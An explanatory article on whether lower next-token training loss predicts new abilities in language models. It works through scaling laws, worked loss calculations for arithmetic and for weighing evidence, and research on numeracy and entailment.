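# Arithmetic and evidence-weighing as abilities predicted to emerge from lower training loss in language models

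## What does it mean to say that lower loss predicts new abilities?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. During pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, this is its only task. Models built this way can nonetheless add numbers, translate, write programs and answer questions about documents, and larger models can do things that smaller ones of the same design could not. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could have predicted these new abilities. In 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, suggested as a rule of thumb that some of the abilities that current models lack, but that would help them predict their training text, will emerge later. Two of his examples were arithmetic and judging whether evidence supports a claim.

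### Next-token loss

A model reads and predicts text in units called tokens. A token is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, or one or more digits. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss on the token that actually comes next is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, in units called nats. Full confidence in the right token costs nothing, a probability of one half costs 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. Over a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the next-token loss is the average:

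$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Take the sentence "The shop opens at nine." and some invented but plausible probabilities:

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| shop | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| opens | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| at | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| nine | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| . | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The losses add up to 15.24, so the average is 2.54 nats. Most of that comes from "shop", which hardly anything could have foreshadowed.

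Pre-training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in small steps, each of which tends to make the actual next tokens more probable. The procedure doesn't specify how the network should achieve this. Suppose the page gave the shop's opening hours three paragraphs earlier, and the network acquires an internal routine for looking them up. If this doubles the probability of "nine" to 0.40, the loss on that token drops by 0.69 and the average for the sentence drops to 2.42. Training tends to strengthen whatever lowers the loss, and this is the whole basis for expecting abilities to emerge from training on prediction.

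### Why the average is predictable and single abilities are not

How far the loss will fall in a bigger model is a question with a surprisingly good answer. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the weights, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions) and measured the loss on web text held back from training. Where neither data nor computation ran short, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters $N$, with $N_c$ a fitted constant:

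$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95. Loss followed the same form of curve as the amount of data or computation grew, and some of the trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) later extended the curve relating loss to computation by two orders of magnitude when they trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and saw little or no departure from it. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted $L(C) = aC^b + c$, where $L$ is loss and $C$ is computation, to models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation than GPT-4. The formula predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code with high accuracy. OpenAI made the prediction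 shortly after the run began, without looking at partial results.

The constant $c$ stands for loss that no amount of computation removes. For example, the next word in a text may give a shop's opening time as nine or ten, and often nothing earlier in the text settles which. The rest of the formula is not guaranteed to hold. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, since different experimental regimes can have different slopes. It also stresses that the exponents are small. With the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for computation, using ten times as much computation lowers the loss by only about 11 percent.

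None of these formulas contains a term for addition, or for anything else a user would recognise as an ability. In the example sentence, doubling the probability of "nine" lowers the average by exactly as much as doubling the probability of "shop" from 0.002 to 0.004. The first improvement might come from looking up the opening hours and the second from slightly better statistics about which nouns follow "The", but the average doesn't distinguish between them. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare the situation to weather, where seasonal averages are far steadier than any single day. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) still started from the same contrast between predictable loss and abilities that are hard to predict.

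### What counts as a new ability

Testing whether a model can add requires a measurement separate from its loss. A base model, which has only been pre-trained, continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions, so researchers usually test it with a few-shot prompt. Brown and colleagues gave the model solved examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, followed by one unsolved case, without changing its weights. A prompt for addition might list 48 + 76 = 124 and several more finished sums, then end with 31 + 85 =. If the model can add, the most likely continuation is 116. Researchers compare the share of right answers with chance level, the score expected from guessing, which is 25 percent on a test with four options and close to zero on open-ended sums.

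*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Most of the literature starts from this definition, and the idea is the same if falling loss replaces growing size. However, the paper's graphs mostly show performance staying near chance for a long stretch and then climbing steeply, and later authors have tended to treat the steepness as part of what "emergent" means. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes these abilities as appearing abruptly, without gradual improvement, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as appearing "suddenly".

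Emergence and abruptness are better defined separately. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, point out that emergence requires no discontinuity in the study of complex systems, where the term has a longer history. Fluid dynamics emerges from the motion of molecules because a few bulk quantities are enough to describe the fluid, however gradually one adds the molecules. (They would not apply the word to language models unless researchers also found new, simpler representations inside the network, which is a stricter test than anyone applies to addition scores.) Many abilities could therefore be emergent and still arrive slowly. An ability appears abruptly if its score climbs from chance level to good performance within a small part of the range of size or loss under study.

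### Steinhardt's two posts

The rule grew out of Steinhardt's (2022) argument, in the January blog post *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, that growth in scale keeps producing new kinds of behaviour in machine learning. He borrowed the phrase "more is different" from the physicist Philip Anderson. Steinhardt used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase, and "phase transition" for the sharp cases. His example of a sharp change was uranium, which sets off a nuclear reaction when enough of it is packed together. His example of a more continuous one was the division of labour that develops as a population grows.

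Few-shot learning in GPT-2 and GPT-3 was one of Steinhardt's main examples of a phase transition. He also listed other potential examples that he thought were individually less clear-cut. These included GPT-3's few-shot arithmetic and the performance of Gopher, a DeepMind model, on FEVER, a test of judging whether evidence supports or refutes a factual claim. Steinhardt concluded that extrapolating trends is, at least in part, a self-defeating way to forecast AI, because the trends themselves include more and more breaks.

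His 2023 post was somewhat less pessimistic. Abilities may break from their past trends, but the loss seems not to, so he proposed predicting abilities from the loss. He called an ability "a good candidate for future emergent behavior" if it would lower the training loss and existing models lack it. Elsewhere in the post he wrote, more strongly, that such a capability "will likely emerge". He wrote that the rule "retrodicts" many past examples, meaning that it would have predicted them if applied beforehand. One is in-context learning, because working out what sort of task a passage contains helps predict the rest of it. Arithmetic and evidence-weighing are two more, because some of the training text contains sums and some contains arguments from evidence. For other cases he added a second principle, about complex strategies replacing simple ones.

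The description of the Gopher result changed slightly between the posts. The 2022 post used it to illustrate the ability to make use of side information. The 2023 post described it as an understanding of whether evidence supports a claim, which is a much stronger conclusion to draw from a score on one fact-checking test. Wei and colleagues, who cite the first post, list the same result more plainly as using open-book knowledge for fact checking.

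Set out as an argument, the rule runs:

1. The next-token loss of new models will keep falling.
2. A model with the ability would have a lower loss than the same model without it.
3. Current models lack the ability.
4. So the ability is a good candidate to appear in later models.

The scaling laws support the premise that loss will keep falling, at least over the range tested so far. The premise that the ability would lower the loss is a claim about text, so it requires explaining why arithmetic and judging evidence would each make ordinary text easier to predict. We judge whether current models lack an ability by their test scores, so the records of addition and fact-checking across model sizes are relevant. However, a model may be gradually improving at a task while its score stays at chance and its average loss falls smoothly.

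The conclusion does not strictly follow even if all the premises are true, as Steinhardt conceded in a footnote, because training might lower the loss in other, easier ways. Long multiplication casts doubt on this step, since it should also lower the loss, yet the ability lags. Testing whether today's models follow the evidence they are given helps check whether the ability that appeared matches the one the argument predicted. Explaining past results cannot show how good the rule is, because Steinhardt knew about arithmetic and FEVER before he wrote it down. Judging the rule requires testing it on abilities that someone named in advance.

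Steinhardt's rule is informative mainly because of its premise about lowering the loss. Wei and colleagues had already suggested that tasks models cannot yet do are prime candidates for future emergence. They pointed to dozens of tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collaborative collection of tests, on which the largest versions of GPT-3 and of PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters, scored no better than chance. But a list of everything models fail at is too broad to be a useful forecast. Steinhardt's rule would narrow it to the failures that raise a model's loss on ordinary text.

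### Whether, how suddenly, and when

The rule supports only the claim that an ability will probably appear. It does not support the separate claims that the ability will appear abruptly or that someone can predict at what scale or in which year it will appear.

The premises allow an ability to improve gradually from chance over five generations of models or to appear suddenly. Steinhardt's wording makes this less clear, because his 2023 post describes emergent properties as inherently discontinuous, whereas a year earlier he had explicitly allowed for gradual ones.

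The rule does not predict when an ability will emerge, as a test called Word in Context shows. The test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, which is useful for predicting text. GPT-3 did no better than chance when shown one example, and Brown and colleagues suspected the design of the network or its training objective. Wei and colleagues report that PaLM later rose above chance without the redesign that the GPT-3 team had suggested, after roughly eight times as much training computation as GPT-3. Someone applying the rule in 2020 could have correctly predicted that models would gain this ability, but not how much more computation it would take.

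This also explains why Steinhardt's rule doesn't contradict Wei and colleagues, who hold that no one can predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. They mean extending the curve of the ability's own score, which stays flat until the ability emerges. Steinhardt's rule instead uses the loss and the content of the training text to list candidate abilities, without predicting when each will emerge.

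Numerical forecasts of abilities exist, but they rely on measurements beyond training loss. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on most of a set of Python programming problems by extrapolating from smaller models. The predictions were good except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast. This method requires smaller models that solve each problem at least occasionally, so it can't forecast an ability they lack entirely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a newer approach in which researchers train weaker models a little on the target task, measure how much earlier the ability appears, and fit an "emergence law" to the shift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still describes the way models acquire new capabilities as often difficult to predict, even for their developers.

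### Pre-training and what comes after it

The scaling laws describe loss in pre-training, and Steinhardt's argument treats arithmetic and evidence-weighing as by-products of that stage. The assistants that people use today have also had a great deal of further training. In 2023, such training did not always improve test scores. When OpenAI gave multiple-choice exam questions to the base version of GPT-4 and to the version trained further on human feedback, the two did equally well on average. Since then developers have produced reasoning models, which learn to work through problems in many steps. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* attributes their abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful outputs.

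A modern assistant that multiplies correctly is therefore weak evidence for the rule, because its developers may have trained it to multiply. Base models give better evidence, but it is still imperfect because developers can include maths problems in the pre-training text. For example, OpenAI mixed part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, into GPT-4's pre-training text.

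## Why would arithmetic make ordinary text easier to predict?

Ordinary text contains many numbers that a reader could work out from earlier ones. Textbooks and homework forums print worked solutions where nearly every line follows from the one above. Invoices end with a total, and so do most columns in a company's accounts. A newspaper that reports a rise in burglaries from 4,200 to 4,800 will often add that this is a 14 percent increase. Some cases look less like arithmetic. An obituary of a woman who was born in 1931 and died in 2004 will give her age as 72 or 73, depending on whether she had reached her birthday that year. If a journal has published one volume a year since 1960, a reference to volume 36 will carry the date 1995.

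A model that can't do these calculations has to spread its probability over many numbers, which raises its loss. The increase is easy to calculate for a simple sum.

### The loss on one sum

Suppose a web page reports that a theatre sold 347 tickets on Friday and 285 on Saturday, then gives the total, 632. Many models encode a number of up to three digits as a single token, so they predict the whole total in one step. If the wording makes it clear that a number from 0 to 999 comes next, and the model assigns all 1,000 the same probability, its loss on that token is ln 1000, or 6.9 nats.

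Even rough addition of 347 and 285 narrows down the total. The hundreds alone, 300 and 200, place it between 500 and 698, which leaves about 200 values. Adding 340 and 280 gives 620, and the units can add at most 18, so about 20 values remain. The last digits, 7 and 5, show that the total ends in 2, which leaves 622 and 632, and carrying the ten gives 632.

| What the model has calculated | Values left | Loss in nats |
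|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 6.9 |
| The hundreds | about 200 | 5.3 |
| The hundreds and tens | about 20 | 3.0 |
| The last digit as well | 2 | 0.7 |
| The carried ten as well | 1 | 0 |

Training therefore rewards partial arithmetic at every step. A model can also learn the steps in a different order. If it has learned only that 7 and 5 add up to a number ending in 2, and nothing about the size of the total, it narrows 1,000 candidates to 100 and lowers its loss on the answer by 2.3 nats. The carry, which makes the answer correct, accounts for only a tenth of the total reduction.

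The standard loss rewards a model for narrowing down the candidates, not for predicting a number close to the right one. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) points out that this loss treats number tokens as unrelated categories, so if the correct answer is 632, 631 is as wrong as 17. A model that puts a probability of 0.98 on 631 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999 numbers loses 10.8 nats when 632 appears, which is worse than blind guessing. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that nothing in the way a network represents tokens guarantees any relation between 10 and its neighbours 9 and 11. An untrained network therefore treats the numbers from 620 to 639 as 20 unrelated vocabulary entries.

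Real models do narrow the candidates without reaching an exact answer. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, 10,000 unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The end year can't be calculated, but it has to be later than 1732. On average, the model gave later years 81.7 percentage points more probability than the start year and earlier years combined. Probability fell again 15 to 20 years after the start, presumably because few of the wars and pilgrimages in the training text lasted longer. If all 100 two-digit endings were otherwise equally likely, ruling out 00 to 32 would lower the loss on the ending by 0.4 nats, and narrowing the range to the next 20 years would lower it by 1.6 nats.

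*Tokenization counts* (2024) measured how uncertain a model available through OpenAI's API was about each token of its answers to addition problems. In one group of problems, the model was effectively guessing the fourth digit. Its uncertainty about that digit was about 2.06 nats, and it got about 8 percent of the problems right. In another group, its prediction was mostly split between two tokens, with an uncertainty of about 0.45 nats. Where it was reliably right, its uncertainty was about 0.03 nats. A uniform guess among ten digits would give 2.30 nats, and an even choice between two tokens would give 0.69. The measured values are lower partly because OpenAI disclosed the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, so the measurements are lower bounds.

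### The effect on the average loss

The saving on one sum is large, but sums are rare. Assume, purely for illustration, that one token in 100,000 is a three-digit result like the theatre's total. Going from no arithmetic to perfect arithmetic then lowers the average loss by

$$\Delta L = \frac{6.9}{100{,}000} \approx 0.00007 \text{ nats}$$

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained a model the size of GPT-2 small on English web pages, reaching an average training loss of 2.99 nats. Perfect arithmetic would reduce that loss by about one part in 43,000. According to the exponent Kaplan and colleagues fitted for model size, making the network 0.03 percent larger would reduce it by the same amount.

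No one seems to have published a count of the sums in a training corpus, but there are counts of digits. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran samples of public text through the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model. (A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens.) Digits made up 4.7 percent of the tokens in English web pages and 14.9 percent in mathematical ones. These shares are high partly because Qwen3.8's tokenizer makes every digit a separate token, whereas some others group up to three digits into one. Blind guessing on a three-digit answer gives a loss of 6.9 nats either way, because the losses on the separate digits add up to the loss on the whole number.

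Most of those digits must belong to dates, prices, page numbers and other numbers that nobody could calculate from the preceding text. Even so, the assumed rate implies that English web text contains 4,700 digits for every result that follows from earlier numbers, and the real rate may well be higher. A higher rate would change the conclusion little. If one token in 1,000 were such a result, a hundred times the assumed rate, perfect arithmetic would save 0.007 nats, less than 0.25% of the loss of Zeng and colleagues' model.

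The distribution of numbers in training text matters as well as their quantity. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, round numbers, common dates and small integers dominate, and long numbers are very scarce. Step-by-step demonstrations of how to calculate are also very scarce. An invoice shows the amounts and the total but hardly ever the carrying, so the model has to find its own procedure for getting from the amounts to the total.

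Learning arithmetic lowers the average loss by too little to notice, a problem that *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) raises for tasks in general. To watch arithmetic develop, a researcher would have to track the loss on the answers to sums separately.

### Why a small reward suggests late learning

Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over a batch of text. Zeng and colleagues used batches of 480 passages of 1,024 tokens each, or about 490,000 tokens. If one token in 100,000 were the result of a sum, each batch would contain about five. The rest would adjust the weights to better predict spelling, grammar, names and stock phrases. The five results would also hardly reinforce one another at first, because the easiest way to improve on 347 + 285 is to make 632 more likely after those two numbers, which doesn't help with any other sum.

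Numbers also contain patterns much simpler than arithmetic. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found that digits in the 22.4-terabyte training corpus of OLMo 2, an openly documented model, closely follow Benford's law. This is the observation that, in many kinds of record, a number's first digit is $d$ with probability $\log_{10}(1 + 1/d)$, so 1 comes first about 30 percent of the time and 9 less than 5 percent. A model that learned these nine frequencies, instead of treating the digits 1 to 9 as equally likely, would save about 0.2 nats on every leading digit. If we also assume that numbers have three digits on average, Zhang and colleagues' figure for English web pages implies a saving of about 0.003 nats per token. That is more than forty times what perfect arithmetic would save at the assumed rate.

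A network would probably learn how often each digit appears before it learns arithmetic, and fall back on those frequencies when it can't work out the answer. Shao and colleagues' tests fit this. They built numerical problems whose correct answers use all ten digits equally often and gave them to six open models. Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, often wrote the digit 1 more than 12 percent of the time, when an even spread would be 10 percent. When it made a mistake, the first wrong digit was skewed even more towards small values.

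Gwern Branwen described this progression from common patterns to rare ones in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay responding to GPT-3. In his account, a network first learns which letters are frequent, then which words exist, then which words go together, and only much later how to keep a story consistent. Each stage improves prediction less than the one before. He took the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream" and compared a model that guesses between "he" and "she" with one that always gets the pronoun right. Guessing adds one bit (0.69 nats) to the loss, or less than 0.02 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters, even though any human reader would notice the mistake. Branwen estimated that rarer mistakes, such as calling a character dead ten sentences after calling him alive, add less than ten-thousandths of a bit. Arithmetic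 has an effect of similar size, since its 0.00007 nats per token comes to about 0.00002 bits per character at the 4.4 bytes per token that Zhang and colleagues measured for English web pages.

Branwen summarised the idea as "The last bits are deepest", meaning that the final small reductions in loss demand most of what people call intelligence. He acknowledged that learning such things might take more text than exists, or that a model might keep absorbing literal facts without ever reaching anything more abstract. The second worry is serious for arithmetic, because the remaining loss also includes a great deal of trivia. Learning a minor footballer's birthday lowers the loss slightly, and training does not favour a sum that lowers it by the same amount. But a single arithmetic procedure helps wherever sums occur, while the birthday helps only in texts about that footballer. Hanna and colleagues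 found some support for this kind of sharing in GPT-2 small, where the parts that raised the probability of later years were also active in other tasks that required one number to be greater than another.

A model may also learn arithmetic late despite a lot of practice. Zhang and colleagues cite a training corpus of 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, an earlier generation of Alibaba's models. If one token in 100,000 were the result of a calculation, that corpus would contain 360 million results. Learning to predict them would reduce the average loss per token no more than in a small corpus, but the model would have many more chances to learn after it had stopped improving on more common patterns. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues base a general theory of scaling on the idea that networks learn skills in order of how often they use them.

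### Adding mathematical text

Developers can make arithmetic more useful for lowering the loss by changing the mixture of training text. If one token in 100 were a three-digit result, perfect arithmetic would lower the average loss by 0.07 nats, a thousand times more than in the first calculation. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng and colleagues made the opposite change. They pre-trained one model on ordinary web pages and another on pages without arithmetic. For the second, they turned most numerals into words and removed any page that still contained symbols such as "+" or "=", although they kept common dates and times. The model trained on ordinary pages was far better at predicting short sums such as 4+9-8+8=13. It is hard to say how much of its advantage came from arithmetic, because the other model had seen so few of these symbols that it would have predicted any text containing them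 poorly.

Targeted practice gives clearer results. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained on text written to teach arithmetic. The model reached an overall accuracy above 80 percent on problems outside its training examples, and was more accurate at addition and subtraction than at multiplication and division. *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models* (2025) uses synthetic drills such as 90352 - 19621 and 1/19 of 573097, which are the kind of problem rarely found in a newspaper. These experiments show that next-token training can teach arithmetic when examples are plentiful, which is easier than learning it from the few examples in ordinary text.

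### Errors, order and memorised sums

The theatre example assumes that the page gives the right total, but writers sometimes make mistakes, and the loss rewards predicting what they actually wrote. Suppose two totals in every 100 are wrong. A model that puts 0.98 on the correct total and spreads the remainder evenly over the other 999 numbers has a loss of 0.02 nats when the writer added correctly and 10.8 when the writer didn't, or 0.24 on average. Errors at that rate therefore reduce the saving of 6.9 nats only slightly, though they prevent the loss from reaching zero. If the model instead gave the correct total a probability of 1, its loss on any wrong total would be infinite. A model could lower its loss a little by learning which mistakes people make, such as writing 622 after forgetting to carry.

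Text also often puts the total first, as in "The theatre sold 632 tickets, 347 on Friday and 285 on Saturday." A model reads from left to right, so it can't use the figures for the two nights to predict 632. After 632 and 347, it can get 285 by subtraction, so arithmetic helps it predict the last number instead of the total. If a headline gives a total and the article lists six departments below it, only the sixth figure follows exactly, although the earlier ones can't exceed what remains of the total. Rounding adds further uncertainty, since the newspaper with the burglary figures might print 14 percent, 14.3 percent or "about a seventh".

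A model could get some of the same benefit by memorising the most common sums. There are only 8,100 ways to add two two-digit numbers, but 320,400 pairs of three-digit numbers have a three-digit total. Branwen guessed that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would occupy. If that is about right, a network would save space by memorising two-digit sums and calculating three-digit ones, provided the longer sums appear often enough to matter. In earlier work cited by Shao and colleagues, Razeghi and colleagues found that models are more accurate on numerical tasks when the terms appear more often in the training text, as one would expect if the models rely partly on memory.

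A sum in running prose also requires more of a model than a sum in a drill. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models did significantly better when researchers took calculations the models had got wrong in the middle of written solutions and posed them on their own. The researchers suspected that the models had memorised sums from standalone exercises and could not retrieve them as well in prose. Retesting only the failed calculations exaggerates the gap, since a model that errs at random will get some of them right on any second attempt. Extra difficulty in prose would still be unsurprising, because on the theatre's page a model has to recognise that the next number is the total for both nights, and not Sunday's sales or the number of seats, before adding 347 and 285 can lower its loss.

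## Why would judging evidence make text easier to predict?

Many texts lay out evidence and then state a conclusion. A court judgment reviews the testimony before giving the verdict, and a medical case report lists symptoms and test results before naming the disease. A scientific paper usually presents its results before discussing them. On Wikipedia's talk pages, editors cite sources and object to them before settling whether a disputed sentence stays. A reader who can tell which conclusion the evidence supports is more likely to guess what comes next.

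Evidence constrains the text that follows less tightly than arithmetic does. If ticket sales are 347 and 285, the total must be 632, but a page of testimony only makes a conviction more or less likely. To lower its loss, a model has to estimate that probability accurately.

### The culprit's name

In March 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, used a detective novel to explain why predicting text better requires understanding it better. He was talking to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, in a conversation that Alan Thompson published as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). The novel in his example has a complicated plot and many characters. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and is about to name the criminal, and the model has to predict the next word, which is the name. Huang added that naming the murderer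 takes a fair amount of reasoning.

Suppose the novel has two suspects, A and B, and at first nothing favours either of them. The reader then finds three independent clues, each of which is four times as likely to turn up if A is guilty as if B is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds by four for each clue:

$$\frac{1}{1}\times 4\times 4\times 4=\frac{64}{1}$$

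Odds of 64 to 1 give A a probability of 64/65. The expected loss on the name is the loss if A did it and the loss if B did it, each weighted by its probability:

$$-\frac{64}{65}\ln\frac{64}{65}-\frac{1}{65}\ln\frac{1}{65}\approx 0.08\text{ nats}$$

| Clues the model has weighed | Odds on A | Probability of A | Expected loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| One | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
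| Two | 16 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| Three | 64 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

As with addition, a partial ability already helps.

To predict the text well, a model must also judge how strongly the clues favour a suspect. Suppose the three clues are statements from three villagers who each say they saw A near the house, but all of them are repeating what the same barmaid told them. Their statements amount to one clue, and the right probability for A is 0.80. A model that counts them as three separate clues and gives A a probability of 64/65 has an expected loss of 0.85 nats, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by ignoring the villagers.

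The figure of four also has to apply to detective novels, which differ from real crimes. Police who found a bloodstained glove in A's drawer would take a strong interest in A, but an experienced reader who comes across the same glove in chapter two of a detective novel may well start to suspect B.

### Averaging over hypotheses

The same reasoning works for any number of hypotheses and for any word in the text. Call a hypothesis $h$ and the text so far $x_1,\dots,x_t$. The best possible prediction of the next token is

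$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=\sum_h p(h\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\;p(x_{t+1}\mid h,x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

The formula averages the hypotheses' predictions, weighting each one by the probability of its hypothesis given the text so far. After each new token, every hypothesis's weight is multiplied by the token's probability under that hypothesis, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to one. Hypotheses under which the author's words are more probable gain weight at the expense of the others, as the hypothesis of A's guilt did in the novel.

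The hypotheses can be about the writer as well as the events. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, treat the probability of a text as an average over everything its writer might believe. Their example is "We swung our swords. That was ever so long ago," which a legendary Viking hero is much more likely to produce than a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker. After the first sentence, a good predictor will therefore give the Viking most of the weight and assign a higher probability to text about battles than to text about coffee filters.

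The formula describes the best possible predictor, and a network could come close to it without containing anything like a list of hypotheses. Some evidence suggests that networks do extract hidden facts about a writer. In the conversation with Huang, Sutskever recalled an experiment from before GPT-1 in which OpenAI researchers trained a small network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. They found a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Nobody had labelled the reviews, but tracking the reviewer's mood helps with prediction because pleased and angry customers go on to write different things.

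Any one conclusion lowers the loss only modestly. If a question has two equally likely answers, knowing the answer in advance lowers the total loss on the text that follows by at most 0.69 nats on average, because the model learns the answer anyway once it reads the verdict. Working out a three-digit sum can lower the loss by ten times as much. Evidence that picks out one of fifty equally likely diseases could lower it by up to 3.9 nats. Judging evidence therefore has to help often to lower the loss much, and text offers many occasions for it. For example, a sentence that begins "Surprisingly" is easier to continue for a reader who knows what the earlier findings would have led people to expect.

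### What a writer leaves unsaid

The strictest relation between evidence and a claim is entailment, in which the evidence can't be true unless the claim is. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat". Linguists have long argued about whether a system trained only on text could learn such relations, because text contains words but no direct record of what they refer to. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen proved that, under certain assumptions about writers, sentence probabilities are enough to determine which sentences entail which others.

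Their simplest version assumes a writer who picks at random from all the sentences he believes to be true. Someone who has just written "John has at least two cats" is as likely to continue with "John has at least one cat" as to repeat himself, since he must believe both. The two probabilities differ in the other direction, because a writer who thinks John has exactly one cat can write "at least one" twice but can't follow it with "at least two". So one sentence entails another if and only if the second is as likely to follow the first as the first is to follow itself.

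No one writes like that, so Merrill and colleagues went on to a more realistic writer, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. This writer tries to be informative and brief. If he has beliefs $w$ and has already written $x$, the probability that he adds $y$ is

$$p(y\mid x,w)\propto \exp\big(\alpha\, I(y\mid x,w)-c(y)\big)$$

Here $I$ is the information that $y$ adds for a reader who has already taken in $x$, $c$ is the cost of writing $y$ (its length, for example), and $\alpha$ sets how much the writer cares about being informative. If $x$ entails $y$, then $y$ adds nothing and only its cost remains. The same is true of repeating $y$ straight after writing it. The theorem uses repetition as a measure of how rare an uninformative sentence should be, and says that $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

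$$\frac{p(x\,y)}{p(x\,\text{end})}=\frac{p(y\,y)}{p(y\,\text{end})}$$

where "end" means that the writer stops. Suppose that, after writing "I have a cat", people are a thousand times less likely to write it again than to stop. If "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", then after the first sentence they should also be a thousand times less likely to add the second than to stop. "One is orange" would be a more common addition, since it tells the reader something new.

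This supports the argument from training loss. A model that predicted such writers perfectly would have to give low probability to redundant sentences, so its probabilities would separate the entailed sentences from the rest. But the proof assumes that writers say only what they believe, that readers absorb everything the first time, and that the model's probabilities are exactly right. Merrill and colleagues estimated that determining entailment between four-word sentences by counting sentences would take about ten billion sentences of text, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would take ten million times as much.

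A neural network can generalise beyond the sentences it has seen, so it might need far less text. Merrill and colleagues were still doubtful, because the test relies on the probability that someone writes the same sentence twice in a row. People rarely do this, so a model can estimate the probability badly with almost no increase in its average loss. They confirmed that the method works to some extent in an artificial language of seven utterances, using very simple models and text from simulated writers, and left tests on real language models for future work.

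### The test on real models

In a later test, *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the formula to pairs of sentences that people had labelled as entailed or not. They used only sentence probabilities from 12 models, ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters, and never asked a model whether one sentence followed from another. On four large collections of such pairs, the score separated entailed pairs from the rest well above chance, though far from perfectly.

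According to the theory, entailed sentences should be unusually rare, since they add no new information. The models gave them higher probability than the other sentences, so the test worked only with its sign reversed. When the researchers fitted the formula's weights to labelled pairs instead of taking them from the theory, the fitted weights mostly had reversed signs too.

Writers are much more redundant than Grice's account implies. Merrill and colleagues searched books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and web answers for sentences already entailed by the preceding five. They used two automatic classifiers, then checked by hand, and found such sentences at rates from 0.24 percent in Wikipedia to 1.88 percent in one collection of news articles. By their estimate, a writer who avoided redundancy would produce fewer than one such sentence in 22,000.

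About 44 percent of the entailed sentences repeated something. For example, a bar customer complained of a lemon in his beer and added that it was not an orange. Another 36 percent were summaries or conclusions, as when a restaurant reviewer listed the problems with the oysters and then said he was disappointed in them. One Wikipedia example comes close to the kind of reasoning Steinhardt had in mind. The article says that all known sphenacodonts, a group of extinct animals, are carnivores except for certain therapsids, and that *Glaucosaurus* is neither a therapsid nor a carnivore. It concludes that the animal is very likely to be an edaphosaur, the only other possibility.

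Merrill and colleagues investigated which kind of redundancy had reversed the test's result. Writers may repeat themselves in case the reader missed something, but the result was still reversed in a version of the test that corrected for this. They thought explanations were a more promising candidate. A conclusion is easier to understand after the reasons for it, so writers who give the reasons may also be more willing to state the conclusion. They called this account preliminary and acknowledged that errors in the models' probabilities could have reversed the result instead.

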